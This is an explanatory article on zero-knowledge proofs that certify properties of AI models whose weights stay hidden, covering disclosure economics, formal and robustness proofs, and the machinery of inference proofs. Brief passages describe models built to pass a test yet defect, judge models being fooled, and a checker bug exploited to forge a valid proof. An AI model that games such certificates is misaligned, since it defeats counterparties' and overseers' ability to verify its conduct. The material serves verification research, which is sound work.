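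As Hotz and Xiao summarise it, the argument requires a way to verify disclosures at negligible cost. If each proof costs £20, the best model's owner still discloses and keeps £70, but the middle model's owner stays silent and accepts £45, because disclosing would leave only £40. Unravelling also weakens if some owners lack the tools to prove anything. If half the owners of each kind of model can't produce a proof, and everyone who can prove a score of 90 or 60 does so, the silent models average 52.5 and the owner of a model that scores 30 can hide among them. Cheap and widely available certificates would therefore leave owners with less privacy, even though each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge.

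The threat limits work differently, because attackers already leave silent programs alone. A program with a £10 million limit gains nothing by proving it, so unravelling need not start. But suppose a marketplace requires proof of a limit of at least £5 million, and every program that can prove it does. The remaining silent programs have limits between £1 million and £4 million. A £4 million threat works on all of them, and it costs the attacker £40,000 and brings in £50,000, so these programs lose their protection even though they have disclosed nothing.

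*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games of this general kind, in which a sender who has evidence doesn't prefer the receiver to know everything. Under certain conditions, the sender can do about as well in some equilibrium as if she had committed in advance to a plan for what to reveal. In other equilibria, she does worse than if she had no evidence to disclose, because the receiver interprets her silence unfavorably.

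### Revealing only to players who keep their side

Unravelling also fails when evidence of one fact exposes another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 doesn't. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. A sneak attack on the right place would help country 1, but a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help, so it won't attack without knowing which place is right. Inspectors who assessed the army would also find the weak point.

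A numerical example shows why this leads to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 wins with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.3, so they expect 0.7 and 0.2 from war and will accept any offer at least that high. If the two types are equally likely, country 1 can offer 0.7, which both types accept, and keep 0.3. Or it can offer 0.2, keeping 0.8 against a weak opponent and getting 0.1 from a war against a strong one, for an average of 0.45. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war half the time. A strong country 2 could invite the inspectors in and receive an offer of 0.7, but it already expects 0.7 from fighting, and the inspection would expose it to a sneak attack.

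The table compares this outcome with two ways of avoiding war.

| Arrangement | Country 1's average | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offer, with war if country 2 is strong | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Certificate of strength only | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Disclosure in return for an agreed split | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A certificate that proved only the army's strength would prevent the war and keep the weak point secret. But country 1 would offer a strong opponent exactly 0.7 and take the whole gain, so country 2 would have no reason to pay even a small sum for the proof.

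The last row requires programs that disclose conditionally. In the program games DiGiovanni and Clifton study, each program also controls who receives its owner's private information, and this can depend on the programs the other players submit. Country 2's program reveals everything, including the weak point, but only to a program that will give a strong country 0.8 and a weak one 0.3 and won't attack. It reveals nothing to any other program and punishes it. The secrecy is part of the punishment, because a player who knew the punisher's private information might be able to exploit it.

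DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when players use programs that can verify one another's disclosures, the payoffs they can reach in equilibrium are exactly those that meet two conditions. Some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's private information, must produce the payoffs, and each player, knowing only their own information, must expect at least as much as the others could hold them down to. When players can't disclose their information, the plan must also ensure that nobody gains by lying about it, which rules out some efficient agreements.

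The programs in this proof recognise one another by identity, so they have the clique program's weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore build a second version, based on Oesterheld's simulating programs, which discloses and cooperates when it finds that the others do the same. Like Oesterheld's programs, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and a shared random signal makes all the copies do this together. This makes the program slightly exploitable. A player who switches to another program gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game, or about 0.1 if u is 5 and ε is 1%.

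Players who share source code so that others can check these conditions may give away their private information before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from the private data, or using a sealed box like Hanson's that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something another player refused to disclose. An owner might also be able to use a certificate, by committing to a program and its data together and proving that the program discloses only to players who disclose in return.

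### Several certificates about one model

Zero knowledge limits what each proof reveals beyond its statement, but it doesn't limit what several statements reveal together. In the earlier example, where half of 1,024 equally likely programs are certified, one certificate leaves 512 candidates. If each further certificate also halves the list, ten certificates leave one candidate, and the verifier has identified the model as surely as with a weight hash. Certificates for rare properties narrow the list faster. One for a property that only one model in a hundred has reveals as much as six or seven for properties that half of all models have.

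Refusing to prove a property can also reveal information. If an owner proves that a model scores at least 90% on a test but declines to prove 91%, others can infer that the score is probably between the two.

Owners can reveal less by proving several properties in a single statement. Suppose there are three independent properties, each held by half of all models. If a model lacks one and the owner answers three separate requests, the verifier learns which one is missing. If the verifier asks only for a proof of all three together, a refusal reveals at most that the model lacks one or more of them, which leaves seven of the eight combinations possible. A model that has all three reveals the same amount either way.

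Owners can also make a fresh commitment for each counterparty, using a new random number, so that two counterparties can't tell by comparing commitments whether they dealt with the same model. The drawback is that an owner could prove safety for one model and ability for another under different commitments. A verifier who wants both properties in one model should ask for both proofs against the same commitment.

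### A hidden price

Auctions and sales are a fully worked example of hiding a rule while proving things about it. In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into outcomes and payments. A seller normally commits to a mechanism by publishing it, which can expose the seller's costs or aims. Cryptography lets the seller commit to the mechanism while keeping it secret.

Suppose a seller has a secret price between 0 and 7. The buyer states what the item is worth to them, and the sale goes ahead if this is at least the price. If there is no sale, the buyer should learn only that the price was higher than their value.

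The seller writes the price in binary and commits to each digit separately. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and everyone knows two numbers, g and h, that chance has picked from a suitable set. To commit to a 0, the seller chooses a random exponent r and publishes gʳ. To commit to a 1, the seller publishes hʳ. Either way, the result is a random-looking number that doesn't reveal the digit. The seller also can't change the digit later, because knowing how to write the same number both as a power of g and as a power of h would mean knowing which power of g equals h. For large primes, nobody has a feasible way to find that exponent without a quantum computer. (This is why the seller mustn't choose g and h.)

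Suppose the price is 5, or 101 in binary, and the buyer's value is 2. The seller must prove that the price is at least 3, or 011. This is true exactly when the first or second digit of the price is 1 and the first or third digit is 1. So the seller proves knowledge of an exponent of h for at least one of the first and second commitments, and then for at least one of the first and third. A standard procedure does this without showing which one. The buyer learns that the price is from 3 to 7.

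The seller can also prove that a hidden rule gives buyers no reason to lie. Suppose a rule has two secret prices, *s* for the first half of the chance of getting the item and *t* for the second half. A buyer who reports a value *v* gets nothing if *v*/2 is below *s*. If *v*/2 is at least *s* but below *t*, the buyer pays *s* for a 50% chance. If *v*/2 is at least as high as both prices, the buyer pays *s* + *t* and gets the item for certain. If *s* is 6 and *t* is 2, a buyer who values the item at 10 gets nothing by telling the truth, but could claim to value it at 12 and buy it for 8. Buyers can never gain by lying exactly when *s* is no greater than *t*. The seller can commit to the two prices and prove that they meet this condition before the buyer reports anything, then prove afterwards that the outcome followed from them. A buyer who gets the item for certain learns the total, but not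 how it divides between *s* and *t*.

The same method works for any rule a computer can run. The seller commits to every intermediate digit of the calculation and proves each one is correct. For example, an employer could promise a worker a fixed share of net revenue and prove that the expected wage covers the worker's effort, without stating the share. The employer may want this because it would also prevent employees from comparing their terms.

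For small sales like these, a smartwatch can handle the calculations. Economists also broadly agree on what to prove about a mechanism, mainly that nobody loses by taking part and nobody gains by lying, and they can write both conditions as formulas. Owners of AI models don't yet have a comparable agreement, or a formula, for what makes a model trustworthy.

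## Writing the property as a statement that can be proved

An owner who wants to certify a model first has to write the property as an exact statement. Every zero-knowledge proof concerns a statement with three parts: public data x, which both parties can see; hidden data w, which only the prover has; and a relation R(x, w), a test that a computer can run on x and w. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows some w for which R(x, w) is true.

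It is easy to choose the wrong relation. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit for citizens who earn less than $30,000. The threshold is x, the citizen's income is w, and the relation is "w is less than x". But a citizen who earns more can satisfy this relation with w = 5, since nothing ties w to their real income. To prevent this, the tax office could give each citizen a signed commitment to their income, and the relation could also require w to match it.

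Relations about models need the same kind of tie. Let W be the hidden weights, r a random number, and c the commitment the owner computes from them. Let f_W(q) be the model's answer to an input q. The table gives four claims an owner might make. Each relation also checks that W and r produce c.

| Claim | Public data x | Hidden data w | What the relation checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave answer y to input q | c, q, y | W, r | f_W(q) = y |
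| It scores at least t on a test | c, t, the questions and correct answers | W, r | f_W answers at least t questions correctly |
| It came from training procedure S | c, S, a commitment to the training data | W, r, the data D, the random choices s | S(D, s) = W, and D matches its commitment |
| It meets condition P on every input in a set Q | c, P, Q | W, r, an ordinary proof π | π is a valid proof that P holds for f_W(q), for every q in Q |

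*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 27 studies into proofs of inference, testing and training, which correspond to the first three rows. The last row is the strongest claim about conduct, because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

Even a sound relation can be coded incorrectly. Most proof systems need the relation as a long list of equations that use only addition and multiplication modulo a large prime. *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023) points out that if the equations don't match the intended condition, the proof may not establish what people expect. This happened in 2026, after Google researchers published a zero-knowledge proof that they had an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*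 (2026) describes how, two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to produce a valid proof that it had an even better circuit, though it had made no quantum breakthrough. Google has since patched the bugs.

### Covering every input

A computer can check one answer by running the model once, and if the set Q is small, it can run the model on each input. In the one-bit game, where a program receives a certificate by outputting C when its bit is 1, Q contains a single input, so a proof of one answer is enough.

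But a real negotiating model would also take messages as input, and the useful condition would be that it outputs C when the bit is 1, whatever the message. If a message is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible messages. That is too many to test, so the owner finds an ordinary mathematical proof, π, that covers them all, and adds it to the hidden data. The relation then only has to check that each step of π is valid.

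The cryptography adds secrecy to π but no evidence about the model, so an owner who can't prove the property with the weights visible can't prove it in zero knowledge either.

One way to prove something about every input is to suppose that a counterexample exists and derive a contradiction. Take a reciprocator that reads a bit and a message. If it ever broke the condition, three facts would be true at once:

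1. The bit is 0 or the output is C. (This describes the program.)
2. The bit is 1.
3. The output is not C.

Facts 1 and 2 together imply that the output is C, which contradicts fact 3. So there is no counterexample, and since none of the facts depends on the message, this holds for all 10^5000 messages.

The program could be far larger without making the proof any longer. Suppose it outputs C immediately when the bit is 1 and runs a network with a trillion weights only when the bit is 0. Fact 1 is still true, so the same two steps prove the condition without any analysis of the network. Owners can use this method whenever a simple rule can enforce the condition. It works for blocking every payment over £500 that lacks a signed approval, but not for preventing misleading sales pitches, because no simple rule can recognise them.

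### Checking formal proofs in zero knowledge

SAT solvers are programs that find contradictions like this one in formulas with many thousands of variables. To check software, engineers write a formula that describes both the program and an error, then use a solver to show that nothing can satisfy it. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents ZKUNSAT, a system that checks the steps leading to such a contradiction while hiding them. The verifier learns only the number of steps and an upper limit on the length of each.

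In tests on formulas from four Linux and Windows drivers, the method checked each proof in under five minutes. The tests limited every loop in the drivers to a fixed number of repetitions, so the proofs don't cover longer runs. Programs with a lot of decimal arithmetic took up to about three hours, and one proof with 600,000 steps ran out of memory. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) attributes the memory problem to storing a separate commitment for every intermediate step, and proposes a way to reduce memory use.

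In these tests the formula was public and only the reasoning was secret. An owner with a hidden model has to hide the formula too, because it describes the model. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) shows that a proof about a secret formula is worthless unless the formula is also shown to describe the program. An owner could commit to an unconditional defector, write a secret formula that describes a reciprocator, and correctly prove that the formula has no solution. The paper addresses this by keeping only part of the formula secret. Luo and colleagues had left the problem for future work, and suggested proving that each piece of the formula matches an instruction in the program.

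Other systems check richer kinds of proof. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, handles formulas that combine true-or-false variables with theories about other kinds of object. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, and it can express almost any theorem, including theorems about software. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford built zkPi, the first system to produce short zero-knowledge proofs that a Lean theorem is true. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, zkPi produced proofs for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematics library, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, an announcement on a website for security researchers.

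zkPi lacks some of Lean's features. To avoid such gaps, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, ran a nearly unmodified Lean checker inside a general-purpose zero-knowledge system. Proving that n + m = m + n took 16 minutes, whereas Lean alone checks the same proof in 2.6 milliseconds. Most of the 16 minutes went on a final step whose cost doesn't grow with the theorem, so larger theorems should suffer less in proportion. The verifier needs about 0.3 seconds. The developers of *Ix* hope to compress the checking of a two-million-line Lean library into a certificate of about a kilobyte, but they describe their software as pre-alpha and warn people not to use it.

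### Hiding a program that cooperates on proof

Wang and colleagues write their relation as "there is a p such that typecheck(T, p) = true", where T is a public theorem and p is its hidden proof. DupocBot searches for such a p, with T being the statement that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. A zero-knowledge DupocBot could skip the search and defect unless the opponent's owner sent a certificate that such a proof exists.

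When two such programs meet, the proof that both will cooperate uses the code of both, so neither owner can write it if both hide their code. The one-bit property avoids this problem because it concerns only one program. Each owner could write the proof for their own program in Lean and hide it with a system like zkPi. A program would then set its bit to 1 if its opponent's certificate passed the check.

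Because the theorem describes a secret program, part of it would still have to stay hidden while remaining tied to the owner's commitment, as with ZKUNSAT's formulas. A program that reasoned about certificates would also need to allow for the fact that a certificate isn't a logical proof, since a false one can pass with negligible probability. The zkPi and ZKUNSAT papers report tests on library theorems, combinatorial puzzles and device drivers, not on programs that play games against each other.

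### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. This might seem to make proving such properties of models hopeless.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it outputs C when the bit is 1. Suppose one could. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M to the end and then outputs C. The new program outputs C when the bit is 1 if M eventually stops, and outputs nothing if M runs forever. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore tell us whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

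Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that has to work for every program, but an owner needs a proof about only one program and can choose one that makes the proof easy. The proof for the reciprocator, for example, took two steps. The theorem does mean that some owners whose programs have the property will never find a proof, so they will go without a certificate. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of bad behaviour.

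Engineers can also avoid the theorem by restricting the kind of program. Regular expressions are short patterns that software uses to search text, and a computer can always decide whether two of them match the same text. For example, (a\*a)\* and a\* both match any number of a's, but some software takes exponentially long to apply the first pattern to certain inputs, which attackers can exploit to overload a server. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Kolesar, Ali and colleagues, 2025) presents Crêpe, a system that lets a company prove it has replaced one secret pattern with an equivalent one. Crêpe tracks how each pattern changes as it reads text one character at a time. There are only finitely many essentially different results, so the comparison eventually returns to pairs it has already checked, and if the patterns have agreed up to that point, they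 always will. Crêpe checked 84% of several hundred proofs in 15 seconds or less, for patterns of up to 60 characters.

Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, do something similar for systems that move between a limited number of states. For example, the owner of a program that asks another computer for a connection, waits for a reply and tries again a few times may want to prove that it won't wait forever. The owner publishes a score for each state and proves that no move of the secret system raises the score and that every step spent waiting lowers it. Scores are whole numbers and can't go below zero, so the waiting must end. Within two hours, one version of the method handled about 4,000 states. Another handled about two million, but only for systems that follow simple linear rules. Berrang and colleagues warn that a detailed enough public specification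 could fit only one system, and the proof would then reveal the system however good the cryptography is.

A neural network with fixed weights is also a restricted program. It does the same number of calculations for every input, so it always finishes, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because a computer could in principle try them all, but that would take far too much computation. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^1888 possible versions. An agent that keeps notes and runs indefinitely is more like a general program, and its owner might have to settle for proving the condition over a limited number of steps, as Luo and colleagues did for loops.

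### Proofs about whole networks

Researchers have made the most progress with a property called local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer to every input close to a chosen one. Two images might count as close if no pixel differs by more than a set amount.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses robustness to test fairness. When a customer applies for a loan, the bank sends a decision together with a number ε. This guarantees that the decision would have been the same for an applicant of any race or gender whose other details differed by no more than ε. To find ε, the bank searches outwards from the customer's details for the nearest point where the decision changes. The network divides the possible inputs into regions and is a simple linear formula inside each one, so the search moves from region to region. On a German credit dataset, each certificate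 took 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 KB. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and FairProof only works for networks with about 100 weights.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) replaced this search with a method called CROWN. A tiny network with one input, a, between −1 and 1, can illustrate it. One neuron computes max(0, a), another computes max(0, −a), and the output is their sum. The owner wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums only shows that the output is at most 2. CROWN instead limits each neuron with a straight line: max(0, a) is at most (a + 1)/2, and max(0, −a) is at most (1 − a)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every a, which proves the claim.

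The lines sometimes fail to prove a true claim. Suppose both neurons compute max(0, a) and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0. CROWN bounds the first neuron from above with one line and the second from below with another. Whichever lines it picks, the difference between them reaches at least 0.5 somewhere in the range, so CROWN cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. The owner could fix this by treating negative and positive values of a separately, but if each of 100 neurons needed its own split, there could be 2^100 cases. Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, and most experts doubt that one exists.

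In Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, the owner runs CROWN privately, commits to the weights and all the lines, and proves that each line is a valid limit and that the sums are right. For networks that use smooth S-shaped curves instead of max(0, a), the owner has to prove that a line stays above a curve at infinitely many points. Checking four points is enough, because the gap between the line and the curve can only be smallest at the two ends of the range or where the curve is parallel to the line, which happens at most twice for an S-shaped curve. Revealing whether these parallel points lie inside the range would leak information about the weights, so PANDA uses a condition that works whether they do or not.

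| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | CROWN with visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof's income network, hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons | 35 s | 1.2 s | under 0.001 s |
| Sorts medical questions by risk, 128 neurons per hidden layer | 23 s | 0.8 s | under 0.001 s |
| Reads handwritten digits, 2.9 million weights | 226 s | 9.6 s | 0.44 s |
| The same size, with S-shaped (tanh) curves | 334 s | 14.3 s | 0.46 s |

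The medical network comes from the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks. The digit-reading network is about 10,000 times larger than those FairProof can handle. CROWN verifies it in less than half a second when the weights are visible, so in this case hiding the weights takes far more time than the verification itself. The times were measured on one processor core with a version of the code that leaves out the zero-knowledge part. Zhong and colleagues expect that part to add only a small constant factor.

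They also estimate that the time grows with the cube of a network's width. If so, a digit reader ten times as wide, with about 218 million weights, would take around two and a half days on the same core. Large language models have billions of weights and lack the plain layered structure that PANDA assumes.

PANDA's proofs also concern a copy of the network with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of the rounding, which was tiny in the largest max(0, a) network and about 6% with tanh curves, but they did not prove a limit on it. They mention another system, Azkaban, that does prove a limit, but its proofs are slower and larger. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, let two parties run CROWN together in 0.1 to 200 seconds, and by Zhong and colleagues' account this also hides the customer's input from the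 owner. But the method assumes that the owner follows the instructions and produces no proof that a third party could check, so it wouldn't suit players who expect to be cheated.

### Properties without a formula

Each of these properties was easy to state, but "trustworthy" is harder. Scaramuzza and colleagues list six dimensions of trustworthy AI: safety and robustness, fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability, and the wellbeing of society and the environment. Local robustness covers part of safety and robustness. Accountability is about which people answer for harm, so no condition on a model's weights could express it.

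"Aligned" roughly means that a model does what people want, or ought to want, across situations that nobody can list in advance. Writing this as a relation requires a rule P that decides, for any input and answer, whether the answer is acceptable. People disagree about which answers are acceptable, and even where they agree, they can usually recognise a good answer but not write down what makes it good. An owner could use a second model as a judge and let P be "the judge approves". A computer can check that, but the certificate would show only that the judge approves, and a judge can be fooled.

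A certificate can be accurate and still mislead when a formula stands in for the quality people care about. A bank whose model rejects every applicant would get the best possible result from FairProof, because changing an applicant's race or gender would never change the decision. A bank that rejected everyone from certain postcodes could also do very well, even if nearly all the residents belonged to one ethnic group. Robustness has the same weakness, since a network may keep misreading a 7 as a 1 however the image varies.

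In the Prisoner's Dilemma this problem hardly arises, because the rules define cooperation as outputting C. But between two companies, cooperation might mean delivering goods of the agreed quality. Even if a model provably accepted every offer from a certified partner, its owner could still send poor goods.

The gap also widens when owners deliberately exploit it. Suppose 5% of the models that pass a test would defect if their owners built them without the test in mind. If 20 of every 100 certified models instead come from owners who built them to pass the test and still defect, then 24 of the 100 will defect, which is those 20 plus 5% of the other 80.

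Such a gap is harder to notice when the weights are hidden, because a buyer who can't study the model has to think of each additional condition before asking for a proof of it.

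## How a proof about hidden weights is built and checked

An inference proof shows only that committed weights gave a stated answer to a stated input, so it doesn't require a formula for good behaviour. In the one-bit game, one such proof is enough for a certificate. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes an everyday use. A customer who pays for one model can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper one, but an inference proof with each reply would reveal the switch.

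The owner rounds the weights to whole numbers, commits to them, and runs the model on the input while recording every intermediate value. The owner then proves that each layer's calculation is correct and joins the layers into one proof. The verifier checks this proof against the commitment, the input and the answer.

### From floating point to whole numbers

Most proof systems work with whole numbers, but models usually run on floating-point numbers. These keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the processor rounds after almost every operation, and the order of operations can affect the result. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can't store 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding 1 again therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258.

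On a graphics processor, the order of calculations can depend on the software and on how many requests the processor handles together. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the same input can therefore give different results, and that one changed token changes every token after it. This is a problem for a proof, which needs a calculation with exactly one right answer.

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimate in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that fixing one order of operations and proving every rounding step would make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Owners instead round the weights to whole numbers, which engineers call quantisation. If the largest weight in a group is 1.27 and the owner wants 8-bit whole numbers from −127 to 127, one unit stands for 0.01, so a weight of 0.314 becomes 31.

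Arithmetic modulo a prime can make a wrong result look correct. Modulo 7, 12 equals 5, so a check that doesn't limit the size of the numbers would accept 5 as the product of 3 and 4. Solberg uses the prime 2,130,706,433. The longest sums in a layer add 32,768 products of two 8-bit numbers and stay below 529 million, so they can't wrap around. This bound holds only if the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can check that for a public model, but the owner of a hidden model has to prove it once.

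### Committing to something the verifier can spot-check

Many provers commit to the weights by hashing an encoded version of them that allows spot checks. Hashing the weights directly with a random number would also stop the prover from changing them, but later proving facts about them to the verifier would be slow.

The weights 3 and 5 can be written as the line 3 + 5x. The owner computes its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 13, 18 and 23, and commits to that list. Any other pair of weights gives a different line, which crosses this one at most once, so its list differs in at least three of the four places. If the owner swaps the weights, checking one place at random catches the swap at least 75% of the time.

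To reveal one entry without sending the whole list, the owner hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This last hash, called a Merkle root, is the commitment. For a list of a million entries, the owner can prove that one entry belongs to it by sending about 20 hashes.

The spot checks leak information because any two entries determine the line, and therefore the weights. Solberg's system also makes its lists twice as long as the data, and each proof reveals entries at 153 random places in every column of weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client recover the whole model, and recommends the system only for models whose weights are public. FlashProve, Anthropic's system, mixes randomness into the commitment to hide the weights. According to Solberg, one such commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

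### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a table of activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, by a table of weights.

| A (activations) | B (weights) | C (A times B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B. For example, the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

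To check the C that the prover supplies, the verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 10), and multiplies B by them, which gives 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Multiplying A by (65, 87) gives (239, 543). Multiplying C by r also gives (239, 543), so C passes. If the prover had changed 43 to 44, the second number would have been 544, and the verifier would have rejected C.

The verifier never multiplies A by B. This saves no multiplications in an example this small, but the saving grows with the size of the tables. If each table has 5,120 rows and columns (the width of Qwen2.5-32B, one of the open models Solberg tested), the full product takes about 134 billion multiplications and the check takes about 79 million. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in 1977.

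The prover must fix C before learning r. A prover who knew that r was (1, 10) could change the second row of C to 53 and 49, because 53 + 490 is also 543. If the verifier picks each number in r at random from all the values modulo Solberg's prime, a false C passes with probability at most one in 2.1 billion.

### The sum-check protocol

Here the verifier had to read B, which the owner wants to hide. With the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, the verifier needs only a single number derived from the weights.

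First, the verifier combines the two results into one, using 1 and 10 again as multipliers: 239 + 10 × 543 = 5,669. Applying the same multipliers to the rows of A gives 1 + 30 = 31 and 2 + 40 = 42. If C is correct, then

31 × 65 + 42 × 87 = 5,669.

The prover now has to convince the verifier of this sum.

1. The prover finds a line that equals 31 at x = 0 and 42 at x = 1, which is 31 + 11x, and another that goes from 65 to 87, which is 65 + 22x. It multiplies them and sends the result, 2,015 + 1,397x + 242x².
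2. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 2,015 and 3,654, and confirms that they add up to 5,669.
3. The verifier picks a random value, say x = 3, where the prover's formula gives 8,384.
4. The prover shows that the two lines equal 64 and 131 at x = 3. Since 64 × 131 = 8,384, the verifier accepts.

A prover who changed 43 to 44 would have to claim a total of 5,679. It could pass step 2 by adding 5 to the formula's first number, but the formula would then give 8,389 at x = 3 instead of 8,384. Any other false formula would also match the true one for at most two values of x, because both are quadratics.

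The verifier needs only one fact about the weights, the 131, which equals −2 × 5 − 20 × 6 + 3 × 7 + 30 × 8. The verifier can work out the multipliers −2, −20, 3 and 30 alone, so the owner only has to prove that one weighted sum of the committed weights is correct. In Solberg's system, the prover repeatedly merges the entries of the encoded list in pairs, using random numbers from the verifier, until one value is left. The verifier spot-checks that each shorter list follows from the one before.

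Longer sums take more rounds. To add up 8,192 products, the prover numbers them with 13 binary digits and replaces one digit with a variable in each round. Each random choice halves the number of terms, so the prover sends only 13 quadratics, one per round. In each round, up to two random values would let a false sum pass, or up to 26 over all the rounds. With random numbers below 2.1 billion, a cheating prover would succeed about once in 82 million attempts. That is too often, so Solberg draws the random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values.

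The quadratics also leak information about the weights. The first number in the example, 2,015, is the product of a sum of activations and a sum of weights, and an observer with enough such numbers could solve for the weights. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy. The prover sends commitments to the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and proves that the committed numbers pass the verifier's checks. To do this, the prover generates a random set of numbers that passes the same kind of checks, adds a random multiple of it to the real set, and reveals only the total.

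### Lookup tables for everything else

Between matrix products, each layer applies functions that are hard to write with only addition and multiplication, such as SiLU, a smooth function similar to max(0, x). For each of these functions, a public table lists every possible input next to its output. The owner proves that every input–output pair in the calculation appears in the table.

Several systems use a method that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. Suppose a table contains 2, 5 and 7, and the owner looked up 5, 2 and 5. The owner commits to the number of times each entry came up: once, twice and never. If the counts are right, then for every X

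1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) = 1/(X − 2) + 2/(X − 5) + 0/(X − 7).

The verifier tests this at a random X. At X = 8, both sides are 5/6.

If the owner replaces the last 5 with a 6, which isn't in the table, the left side becomes 1 at X = 8. An owner who knew X in advance could make the right side 1 as well by claiming that 7 came up once and nothing else did. At X = 9, though, the left side is 61/84, and the same claim makes the right side 1/2. The owner must therefore commit to the counts before the verifier chooses X. For input–output pairs, the verifier also picks a random number β, and the owner merges each pair into the single number input + β × output.

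The method fails if an owner looks up the same false value exactly as many times as the prime, because that many identical fractions add up to 0 modulo the prime. Running a 16,384-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than Solberg's prime, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups of about a billion and checks each group separately.

*A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) shows that for one common kind of lookup proof, the work per lookup depends on which table entries the model reads, not on what the table contains. Choosing a mathematically simpler function therefore does not by itself reduce that work.

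Softmax is harder because each output depends on a whole row of scores, so a lookup table would need an entry for every possible row. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 and 1 give 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing by their total of 10.11 gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Language models use softmax in every layer, but earlier provers for image networks mostly did not need to handle it.

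*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), the first prover designed specifically for large language models, avoids this problem. If the prover subtracts 2.31 from both scores, raising e to the results gives 0.73 and 0.27 with no division. The prover can find 2.31 by any method, because only one shift makes the shares add up to 1, and the verifier checks that they do. The prover then splits each shifted score into digits. Since e^(−3.72) equals e^(−3) × e^(−0.7) × e^(−0.02), three tables of ten entries replace one table of a thousand.

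zkLLM proved single runs of models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

### Joining the layers

Separate proofs for each layer aren't enough, because an owner could prove the first layer on the real input and the second on activations taken from another conversation. Both proofs would be valid, but the answer wouldn't be computed from the real input.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs in a chain. Each proof covers a commitment to the activations that enter the layer and another to those that leave it. The verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Each link is a SHA-256 hash of the previous link, the new commitment and the layer's number. The owner can prove the layers in any order, or all at once on different machines, and needs far less memory than for a single proof of the whole model.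 The chances of accepting a false proof add up across the layers, but for 32 layers Wang puts the total at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. Wang has measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and the figures for GPT-2, whose width is 768, are projections.

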